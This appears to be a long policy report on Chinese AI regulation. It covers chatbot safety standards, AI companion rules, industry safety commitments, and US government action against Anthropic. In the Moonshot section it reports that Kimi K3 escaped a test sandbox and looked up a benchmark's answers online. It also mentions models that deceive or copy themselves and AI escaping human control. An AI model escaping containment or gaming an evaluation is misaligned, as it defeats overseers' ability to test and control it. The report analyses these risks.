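- at least 500 questions that it must not refuse.

A company also may not train its models on a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. Staff must then check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean.

Testers put at least 1,000 of the 2,000 questions to the finished chatbot and read the answers, then repeat the test with automatic tools. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of every 300 questions it should refuse, and may refuse at most 15 of every 300 it should answer.

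Without the last limit, a company could make its chatbot safe by having it avoid China altogether. The questions the chatbot must answer cover at least 13 topics, nine of which are national: the country's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. Users get answers to more of their questions, and the state gets a chatbot that discusses the political system within limits the company has tested.

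### What the standard counts as harm

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each. The shares below are calculated from those minimums.

| Group | Risks | Share of risks | Minimum questions | Share of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 26% | 400 | 35% |
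| Discrimination | 9 | 29% | 450 | 40% |
| Harm to businesses, such as copying or leaking trade secrets | 5 | 16% | 100 | 9% |
| Harm to individuals, including health, privacy and reputation | 7 | 23% | 140 | 12% |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | 6% | 40 | 4% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, as risks in their own right | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The political share of the list depends on what counts as political. Three of the 31 risks (10%) are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism. Counting the whole first group raises the share to 26%, but that group includes pornography and terrorism, which most governments also restrict. Harm to users accounts for 18 risks (58%) if it includes discrimination, violations of personal rights and bad advice, so on paper the standard is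 mostly about consumer protection.

However, the 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained only the minimum of 20 about privacy, those would make up about 1% of the sample, so a chatbot could fail every one and still pass comfortably.

Chatbots face a second test on politics and discrimination, because the questions they must refuse need to cover only those two groups of risks. With 20 questions on each topic, a chatbot that refused nothing about subversion, separatism or the national image would miss 60 of the 500 questions, or 12%, and fail because the limit is 5%. It would also fail if it refused nothing about three kinds of discrimination, so the test is as strict about prejudice as about politics, but much stricter about both than about a user's health or privacy. The keyword library is similarly weighted. Of the 2,500 keywords that the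 standard allots to particular risks, 1,600 go to politics and none to individuals' rights.

In practice, officials seem to give politics more weight than it has in the list. Singer and Sheehan report that when specialised CAC teams audited companies, they focused strongly on how often the companies' models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

The standard could still cover catastrophic risks indirectly. A request for help with a bomb might fall under terrorism, harm to another person's health, or "other content prohibited by laws". But a company can meet every minimum without asking its model any questions about pathogens or malicious code. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the standards committee's February 2024 document on which the standard builds, advised companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy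 themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the advice was deliberately left out of the 2025 standard.

The omission looks odd beside the export draft, which would ban exporting techniques for generating malicious code with AI. Chinese officials evidently regard that as a danger, but a chatbot's filing does not depend on it.

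More than half of the 41 organisations that drafted the standard are companies, including Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part. Developers helped write the standard they are assessed against, which may explain why it is precise and achievable. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

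### The draft of April 2023 and the text of July

The clearest evidence of industrial aims comes from the rules on generative AI. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and, with six other agencies, the final version on 13 July. The changes between the two show what officials were willing to give up.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI for the public | Services to the public only, with research and internal use exempt |
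| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values |
| Training data | Companies guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies take effective steps to make it more so |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Companies take steps to make them more accurate and reliable |
| A forbidden answer | Retrain the model within three months so that it cannot recur | Stop and delete it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
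| Users' identity | Companies must collect real names | No such clause |
| Over-reliance | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Fine | Up to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Help for developers | One general article | Articles on chips, shared computing power and public data |

Fortune (2023) reported that technology developed for use in other countries was also exempt. A Chinese company could therefore sell a chatbot abroad that it could not offer at home.

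Between April and July, scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. Companies, above all Baidu, lobbied more quietly. Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared. Singer and Sheehan find many of the scholars' suggestions in the final text. They also point to an analysis by Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who later defended quick, targeted rules in China Daily and helped to draft the chatbot standard. Its title was a phrase common in party circles, meaning that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

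That phrase reverses the usual argument. If falling behind is itself the danger, then loosening a rule counts as a safety measure, and almost any concession to industry can pass as one.

The government's attitude changed between April and July, though language models had become no less hazardous. The economy was weak, and officials had seen how far Chinese companies trailed OpenAI. The NDRC signed the final rules second, after the CAC, and in Chinese regulation the order of signatures indicates influence. Officials later began to assess new regulations in general for their effect on the economy and business confidence.

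The party gave up nothing on political content. The draft required content to reflect the core values of socialism and forbade undermining the state, the socialist system or national unity (What's on Weibo, 2023), and the July text keeps all of this. Industry won relief from clauses that were expensive or impossible to obey. Ordinary users lost some protection, since the duty to prevent over-reliance now covers only minors.

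Several of the changes also corrected bad drafting, which weakens the case that they were made purely to help industry. Nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, and regulators who set an impossible standard end up enforcing it selectively or not at all. The Cybersecurity Law already required real-name registration for many online services, so dropping the clause changed less than it seems. The weaker rule on over-reliance and the removal of the fine are harder to explain as drafting corrections, because companies could have complied with both original provisions.

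Officials may also have had a political reason to relax the rules. Singer and Sheehan suggest that a chatbot's mistake about Taiwan misleads one user, while a social media post can reach millions. If officials came to see it that way, they could loosen the rules without feeling they had given up control.

Keeping foreign competitors out serves both goals because it keeps unfiltered answers from Chinese users and reserves the market for Chinese developers. In February 2023 regulators told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and Western chatbots remain blocked in China.

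### Registrations, and lighter treatment for small firms

The CAC has completed filings faster every year.

| Period | Services filed | Average per month | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | n/a | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 |

The number of apps that only connect to a filed model grew even faster, from 105 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 435 a year later (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)) and 955 by 31 October 2026.

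Singer and Sheehan interpret the faster approvals as growing confidence that companies can control what their models write. City governments also want more models to complete the filing process. Beijing gives companies individual guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, and 216 of the city's models had completed the process by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Officials announced this at a press conference on the digital economy and presented the number of filings as an achievement. A safety regulator would more naturally report how many products failed, but the CAC's notices list only services that completed the process.

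Small companies get lighter treatment in some respects. They can skip most of the testing by connecting to a model already filed with regulators. Many start-ups avoided the rules altogether in 2023 by using open models to build tools for their own staff, according to ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reported that smaller apps kept running when the largest platforms shut down their AI companions in July 2026.

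This lenience has limits. An employee handling a software company's registration told ChinaTalk in 2023 that the process was slow because regulators were still unclear about what they wanted. The costs of a filing are mostly fixed, so maintaining a library of 10,000 keywords that changes every week is a serious expense for a company with twelve staff but a trivial one for Alibaba. Small firms that take the light route also depend on a large developer's filed model.

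Outside the registry, regulators enforce the rules through campaigns. In the first phase of a 2026 clean-up, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). That product count is more than six times the number of services and apps on the lists in October, though a campaign may count small tools and individual agents that never needed their own filing. Officials had removed nearly 1 million AI-made items in one three-month period in 2025, and Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) noted that some of them worried too much regulation would make China fall behind.

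### AI companions

The companion rules are the best recent test, because they came when Chinese AI was strong and the economy was weak. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking and offer "ongoing emotional interaction", such as virtual partners, virtual relatives and characters modelled on the dead.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rules article by article. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. Services must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and let users leave without the character pleading with them to stay. If someone seems suicidal, the company must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Companies may not design a service to replace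 real social contact or cause addiction for users of any age.

The company must submit a safety assessment before launch and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check for it. The maximum fine rises from 100,000 yuan to 200,000 if a breach endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Of the fines that the five sets of rules set themselves, only this one increases when someone is harmed.

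The list of forbidden content starts with threats to national security, subversion and "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that contradict its own. Self-harm and emotional manipulation appear later in the same article.

Industry also influenced the rules. The CAC's draft of December 2025 covered any emotional interaction with a humanlike service, and it banned services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final text covers only ongoing emotional interaction and exempts customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and research. For elderly users, it calls only for guidance, warnings and prompt help. The government had also been promoting companion apps. Dong and Wang (2026) note in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of humanlike AI services") that the State Council called for their faster development in 2025. They support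 the rules but find the definitions unclear.

The rules do not ban AI companions for adults. Even so, ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, would switch off all user-made characters on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Tencent's Yuanbao had already switched off its user-made characters on 30 June. Lv (2026) reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that ByteDance and Alibaba both cited uncertainty, since regulators had not yet issued detailed standards for compliance.

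A fine of 200,000 yuan cannot have worried ByteDance or Alibaba, but a suspension of new registrations could have, as Didi's eighteen months outside the app stores had shown. Closing their custom AI companion features kept that risk away from their main apps, and ByteDance sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) noted that the rules spared workplace agents. The outcome suits Beijing's industrial preferences, but the platforms themselves chose to close the features.

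It also hurt some of the people the rules should protect. Fu (2026), in *'I still miss him'*, interviewed Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when it disappeared. Users had about ten days' notice. Sudden separation is a poor way to treat emotional dependence, and a regulator concerned mainly with users' mental health would have published its detailed standards first or ordered a gradual wind-down.

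Some Chinese users suspect a different motive, that the state wants women to have children and dislikes virtual boyfriends. The evidence for this is thin. A government with that aim would probably not have let adults keep their companions on Maoxiang, and the CAC completed the filing of a humanlike interaction service in September or October 2026. Angela Zhang and the governance researcher Yolanda Ma both gave Fu a simpler explanation, that Chinese regulators had seen young Americans take their own lives after talking to chatbots and wanted to act first.

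### The case for taking the safety aims seriously

California and New York have also recognized the hazard, and both passed laws that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Just Security argues that China is ahead in one respect, because it treats emotional dependence as a harm at any age and makes companies assess their products before launch. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors found that over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share would rather chat only with AI than talk with real people. Parents told reporters they were relieved by the shutdown.

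The strongest argument for a safety motive is the timing of the 2026 rules. The CAC tightened its rules in a weak economy, after evidence of harm had built up, and targeted one kind of product, as a safety regulator should. In 2023, however, it had loosened its rules as the economy worsened, although the hazard had not changed.

The protection is weaker in practice than on paper. Minors can register with an adult's phone number or identity card. Maoxiang's privacy policy said in July that the app "may" check a user's age, so a child who doesn't mention their age might never see the minors' mode. The required assessment covers hours of use and users' ages but does not score dependence separately.

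One measure can also serve more than one goal. A hidden label in a video's metadata identifies the service that made it. A bank can use the label to spot a cloned face, and the police can use it to trace a satirist. Human Rights in China (2026) stresses the second use and describes political requirements as increasingly part of the design of AI systems. That is accurate, but the label is just as useful to the bank, so it can't be classed as only a safety measure or only a means of control.

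The motives behind the rules become visible only when they conflict. Regulators kept the political limits intact through the lobbying of 2023 but gave ground to industry on protections for adult users. Where safety measures interfere little with political or commercial interests, as with labels or protections for minors, Chinese regulators have often moved faster than American ones. The rules have given no comparable place to catastrophic risks. Censors have no reason to object to a dangerous model until someone uses it, and none of the five sets of rules covers a model that stays inside a laboratory.

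The next chance to change this is the general AI law, which China put off during the catch-up years. In July 2026 the NDRC announced that it was speeding up work on the law. If the law requires strong models to be tested for weapons and cyberattack risks before they are used, even inside the company that built them, Beijing will have accepted a burden on industry for the sake of safety alone. The companion rules are the nearest it has come so far, but they regulate a product that few officials consider essential to China's competition with the United States.

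## What state pressure does to safety work in AI firms

The CAC's rules do not require companies to test whether their models can help with weapons, are skilled at cyberattacks or tend to escape human control. Chinese firms therefore decide how much of this testing to do and how much to publish. Fear of the regulator could reduce both. Companies may assign their testers to the problems the state punishes, avoid warning about dangers that officials have not recognised, or stop sharing bad news.

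### What the testers test

Suppose a start-up has ten testers, and eight of them are busy with the filing that the CAC requires for a public chatbot. The other two could test whether the model helps people make pathogens, but no regulator will ask for the result, and officials might later hold a record of a bad one against the company. They could instead recheck the model's answers about Taiwan, where a mistake might get the service shut down. A manager who remembers what happened to Didi will probably assign them to the Taiwan answers.

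China has people who can test AI models for frontier risks. By the end of 2024, the consultancy Concordia AI had counted more than 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, and at least three government-backed institutes had published tests for frontier risks. Companies publish far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

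Companies may have kept some tests private. The count also gives a small model from 2021 the same weight as a frontier model from 2026, so it probably understates how much attention the strongest models get. Even so, nine results by launch averages one per company in almost six years.

The crackdown can explain part of this, because the rules that came out of it gave companies a permanent reason to hire people who check content. But there was little catastrophic-risk work for it to displace. Singer and Sheehan found that "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control until about 2023.

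Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to neglect safety work. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa described Chinese labs as fast followers that leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American labs and expect to build on the results. A company that expects this will spend little on alignment whatever its regulators do.

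### Staying close to the official line

Singer and Sheehan wrote in 2025 that many Chinese AI companies had been fairly free to set their own policies on frontier safety, but might now hesitate to depart from the party's unstated norms. They gave no example of a company that had held back. The companies' international promises offer some evidence on whether any have.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The organisers had approached Chinese companies, but Zhipu was the only one to sign. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Some accounts count 16, leaving out Zhipu. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the two documents were similar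 and in places identical.

The Chinese version came from an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Companies that had not signed a foreign text thus signed a very similar one once a ministry backed it. More of them joined the Seoul list in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). This sequence fits the idea that Chinese firms wait for official backing, and here that backing led them to promise more safety work.

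The signatories promised to red-team their own models (attack them to find severe dangers), be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese text covers data security, critical infrastructure and open-source releases in more depth than the Seoul text does.

However, the Chinese text contains much less about red lines. Companies that sign the Seoul commitments must publish a framework explaining how they assess risks and which ones they would consider intolerable. They also promise, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

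Singer suggests that the crackdown may be one reason for the difference. The government was worried about the campaign's lasting effects and wanted to show that it welcomed AI, and red lines might have looked like another round of restrictions. If he is right, the crackdown weakened the commitments by making officials timid rather than by making companies afraid. A simpler possible explanation is that companies everywhere dislike promising to stop.

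Western companies have retreated from such promises without any crackdown. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an index in which seven experts graded nine AI companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that, according to the index, companies had reversed their positions on red lines and the industry was failing on existential safety, meaning protection against AI that threatens humanity's survival. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *调查：顶尖AI企业安全表现不佳* (2026) ("Survey: leading AI companies perform poorly on safety").

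Companies could also hope to influence future rules by signing the Chinese text. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge that later became a basis for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Because companies had this political reason to sign, a signature is weak evidence of what their testers do.

There are similar doubts about the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible. Later that year it restated the 17 companies' commitments with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation, according to AI Frontiers. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the AI Frontiers article, asks whether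 the association represents momentum or symbolism. So far it looks more like symbolism, at least on openness, because the companies promised transparency and most have published very little, according to SemiAnalysis' figures.

China's official line on AI risk changed in late 2026. In September the foreign ministry dismissed an American call to slow AI development as "fearmongering". On 16 November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If companies follow the party's lead, their publications on loss of control should become more candid during 2027.

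Chinese AI firms have spoken much more openly about capabilities than about safety. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, a very plain idea. Neither statement was politically risky, because Beijing wants strong models.

Individual researchers do criticise the AI race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates a personal essay that Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, published on 13 September 2026. Liu predicted that AI would lead either to communism or to a society in which a few companies control most resources. He broke off his description of communism because he worried that the censors would block the post, but this worry evidently did not stop him from criticising the AI race. He wrote that everyone was "fixated on destroying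 themselves" and that he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race, since other companies would go on if he slowed down.

### The Log4j penalty

The best-documented case of a Chinese technology company getting into trouble over bad news concerns an ordinary software flaw. Log4j is a free tool that programs use to record their activity, and a huge number of online services contain it. In November 2021 Alibaba Cloud's security team found that an attacker could use it to take complete control of a machine. On 24 November Chen Zhaojun, an engineer on the team, reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

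The volunteers released a patch on 6 December, and an anonymous blogger made the flaw public two days later. MIIT, the ministry that would later back the safety commitments, said it first learned of the flaw on 9 December. On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing cyber threat information. SecurityWeek reported that the suspension would last six months, after which the ministry would decide whether to resume the partnership.

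The rule behind the penalty had been in force only since September. According to CPO Magazine, it required Alibaba to tell the software's maker, Apache, immediately and the ministry within two days. Telling Apache first therefore complied with the rule, though headlines often gave the impression that this was the offence. The ministry complained that it had heard about the flaw from a third party and not from Alibaba, according to Asia Financial. Alibaba would have complied if it had also emailed the ministry by 26 November.

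It is debatable whether Alibaba had a duty to report the Log4j flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* describes the rule as covering flaws in a company's own software, and Alibaba did not write Log4j. Whether it broke the rule depends on whether a borrowed component in its services counts as its own product. The ministry could suspend a partnership without settling that question.

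The second email, to the ministry, would also have carried a risk. Security engineers tell as few people as possible about a flaw until a patch exists, because anyone who knows about it can exploit it. If Alibaba had reported on 26 November, the ministry would have known for ten days about an unpatched flaw in computers all over the world. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, publicly praised Chen for telling the developers privately, which gave them time to release a patch before the flaw became public.

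Chinese companies learned from the penalty to report bad news to the state promptly, and telling foreigners became riskier unless the ministry also knew. An AI laboratory could face the same choice if its engineers found a prompt that removes the safeguards from an open model used by hundreds of companies. The safest course would be to warn the model's developer privately the same day. After Log4j, the laboratory's lawyers would also want to inform the ministry, and a cautious one might advise waiting for its reply before warning the developer. The engineers could not be certain whether the 2021 rule covered a model's behaviour, because it was written for software flaws.

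No published AI case has followed this pattern, and the penalty on Alibaba was mild compared with the antitrust fine it received eight months earlier. Nobody seems to have measured whether Chinese engineers reported fewer flaws to foreign projects afterwards. Software projects usually credit the people who find flaws, so a researcher could compare how many Chinese names were credited before and after December 2021.

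### Moonshot's hacking filter

Moonshot has published unwelcome findings about its own model, Kimi K3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese laboratories hide bad news. K3 had been criticized abroad. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that tested its hacking skills found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. NIST reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In August K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, and found a benchmark's answers online.

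When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice exercises, but kept general coding skills (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company also trained a similar version without these cuts and tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the scores.

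| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and the released model still solves well over twice as many tasks as K3. Much of the skill needed for hacking is also needed for good programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

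Moonshot said it did not want K3.1 Pro's open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower aim than making the model harmless. By its own account it succeeded, because K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model without the cuts but scored slightly lower with them. This limit can weaken quickly, though, as each stronger open model from another laboratory raises the level that Moonshot can match.

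Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this part of the announcement unusually frank for a model launch. Moonshot did not have to reveal that an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks or that the released version was much better at hacking than K3.

Chinese state pressure may have contributed. A week earlier, the Ministry of Commerce had published its draft ban on exporting techniques for generating malicious code. Moonshot must have changed its training well before then, but it could have seen the ban coming, because the ministry had consulted major companies over the summer. A model with weaker hacking skills would be easier to defend if officials ever treated its weights as a banned technology.

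But there is no sign of an order, and DeepSeek had already released a model with a higher score without visible trouble. Foreign pressure is at least as good an explanation. British and American tests had exposed K3's weak safeguards, and the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot wants customers abroad and had strong reasons to look responsible. It may also have meant what it announced about misuse, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have described the filter without publishing the scores.

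### Whether the power to stop an industry makes AI safer

Some people in China think that the state's power makes American fears of runaway AI less relevant there. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to an out-of-control AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible.

The crackdown gives this argument some support. The state moved against Ant and Didi within days and ended commercial tutoring with one order, and no court delayed it. It would also have few AI laboratories to deal with, since SemiAnalysis lists only nine leading Chinese developers. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide from a government that controls the power grid and the telecoms carriers. If officials knew that a training run was dangerous, they could probably stop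 it within hours.

The state loses its power over a model when the company publishes the weights, which most leading Chinese laboratories do. If Beijing closed Moonshot tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still run on computers in other countries. To stop a dangerous open model, the state would have to act before its release, which would require knowing what was happening inside the laboratory.

Acting quickly is of little use if a government doesn't know which models are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast government hears about 30% of dangerous models in time, acts on half of those, and succeeds 90% of the time when it acts. It stops 13.5% of dangerous models. A slower government that succeeds only 60% of the time, but hears about 60% of dangerous models in time and also acts on half of them, stops 18%. In this example, the slower government stops more dangerous models because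 it has better information.

The crackdown has done a poor job of getting information about safety problems to the state. In the Log4j case, the ministry learned of one of the worst software flaws in years 15 days after Alibaba told Apache, even though Alibaba was the ministry's partner in sharing news of such flaws. In Zhang's model, too, officials hear of problems late because reporting them is risky. The threat of detention makes this worse. If the state responds to an accident by detaining those responsible, the engineer who first notices a model behaving strangely has a good reason to say nothing and hope that it stops.

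China's lag behind the United States in AI partly offsets this. Dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in American models, whose developers and government testers publish some of what they find, so Chinese officials can often learn of a danger before their own companies' models reach it. Chinese worries about Anthropic's Mythos contributed to the talks of June and July 2026, and the draft ban on exporting tools for malicious code came about three months later. Such warnings help less with failures specific to a Chinese model, and they will become scarce if American companies keep more of their strongest models and test results to themselves.

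The state can also use its power for purposes other than safety. None of the measures of 2020 to 2022 was aimed at a catastrophic risk from AI, and in several cases outsiders still cannot tell how much was law enforcement and how much was politics. An AI laboratory that received an unexplained order to stop would not know whether its model was dangerous or its founder had fallen out of favour. Other laboratories might try to attract less attention instead of testing more carefully. An order to stop would not destroy the model, and nothing would prevent the state from keeping it for its own use.

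Officials must also want to stop, and the slowdown debate of 2026 showed how rivalry with the United States affects whether they do. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies argued that safety might require slower development. Chinese officials paid little attention until 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that combined a plan for a slowdown with a call for tighter chip controls on China. The Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script".

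*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found more scepticism than rejection behind the official statements. The official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei wrote about China and hardly touched on slowing down. Chinese technology experts doubted his motives or thought the plan unworkable. In private, some influential members of the policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. These conversations may not be typical, but a government that consults such people could change its position faster than its newspapers suggest.

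For now neither government is willing to slow down. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limits on development, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Trump had written before the talks that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November he announced that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", which China's short record of the meeting barely describes. The *Qiushi* article that warned about human survival did not call for slowing down.

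Fear of losing the race therefore weakens the argument for crackdown power in the cases that matter most. The state would find it much harder to stop a laboratory that was about to catch up with the Americans than a chatbot that embarrassed the party. Sheehan told Thompson that the race dynamic is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders shared that doubt, they would see much less to lose in stopping a risky project.

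Chinese officials have changed course on a global risk before. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Beijing became serious about climate change in the late 2000s and then did much more than energy security required, such as working to use less coal, which China has in abundance. He thinks Beijing will act on AI safety when officials see it as a domestic problem rather than a foreign demand. If so, an AI accident in China would probably do more to persuade them than further American writing about the risks.

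After such a change, Beijing's ability to act overnight would be an asset, particularly in an agreement with the United States. Beijing could slow its own laboratories without waiting for a new law or a court. It could also lift the slowdown just as fast, and in secret, so American negotiators would have to insist on a way to check that it was still in force.

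## Sudden government action against Anthropic in the United States

In 2026 the US government twice took sudden action against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. These cases help to separate the effects of sudden state action itself from those that depend on a system where courts and newspapers rarely restrain the government, which the Chinese cases cannot do. In February the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled the company a security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

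The comparison is rough, because the American actions hit one company and the Chinese campaign hit whole industries for two years. An effect that appears in both countries probably does not depend on China's system, while one that appears only in China may come from that system or from the size of the campaign.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic had worked with the US military since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. By early 2026 it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon refused any restrictions.

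In a social media post on Friday 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately (quoted in Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited a law (Willkie, 2026). Anthropic expected the Pentagon to rely on a statute that lets it keep designated systems out of its purchases. The government usually reserves the label for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei (Semafor), and had never applied it to an American company (Mayer Brown, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*, 2026). Mayer Brown dates the formal letters to 3 March.

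The government's case was about control. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", and government lawyers told a court in March that the company was an "unacceptable risk to national security". Unlike a truck manufacturer, the developer of an AI model can still retrain it, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it after the military buys it. A commander who relies on Claude in an operation therefore depends on a company that has already objected to some uses. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, since voters elect the president who decides how the country uses force but don't elect its suppliers.

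Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. It called the designation legally unsound and a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. It also said that no punishment would change its position on either use.

The two sides also disagreed about how far the ban reached. Semafor reported that, in theory, Anthropic could no longer work with any company that had military contracts, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell its models through their cloud services. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the Pentagon's letter much more narrowly. In his reading, a consultancy that served the military and a bank could not use Claude on the military contract but could still use it for the bank.

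The military's own conduct somewhat weakens the claim that Anthropic posed an unacceptable risk. It had used Claude in recent operations in Venezuela and Iran. By mid-June, more than three months after the designation, the Pentagon had moved about two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), so many apparently still relied on a supplier it considered dangerous. But the Pentagon may have wanted to replace Claude faster than it could, since an analyst had warned that removing it would be "painful".

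### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in Northern California granted it summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge held that the government had violated the constitution by punishing Anthropic for what it said.

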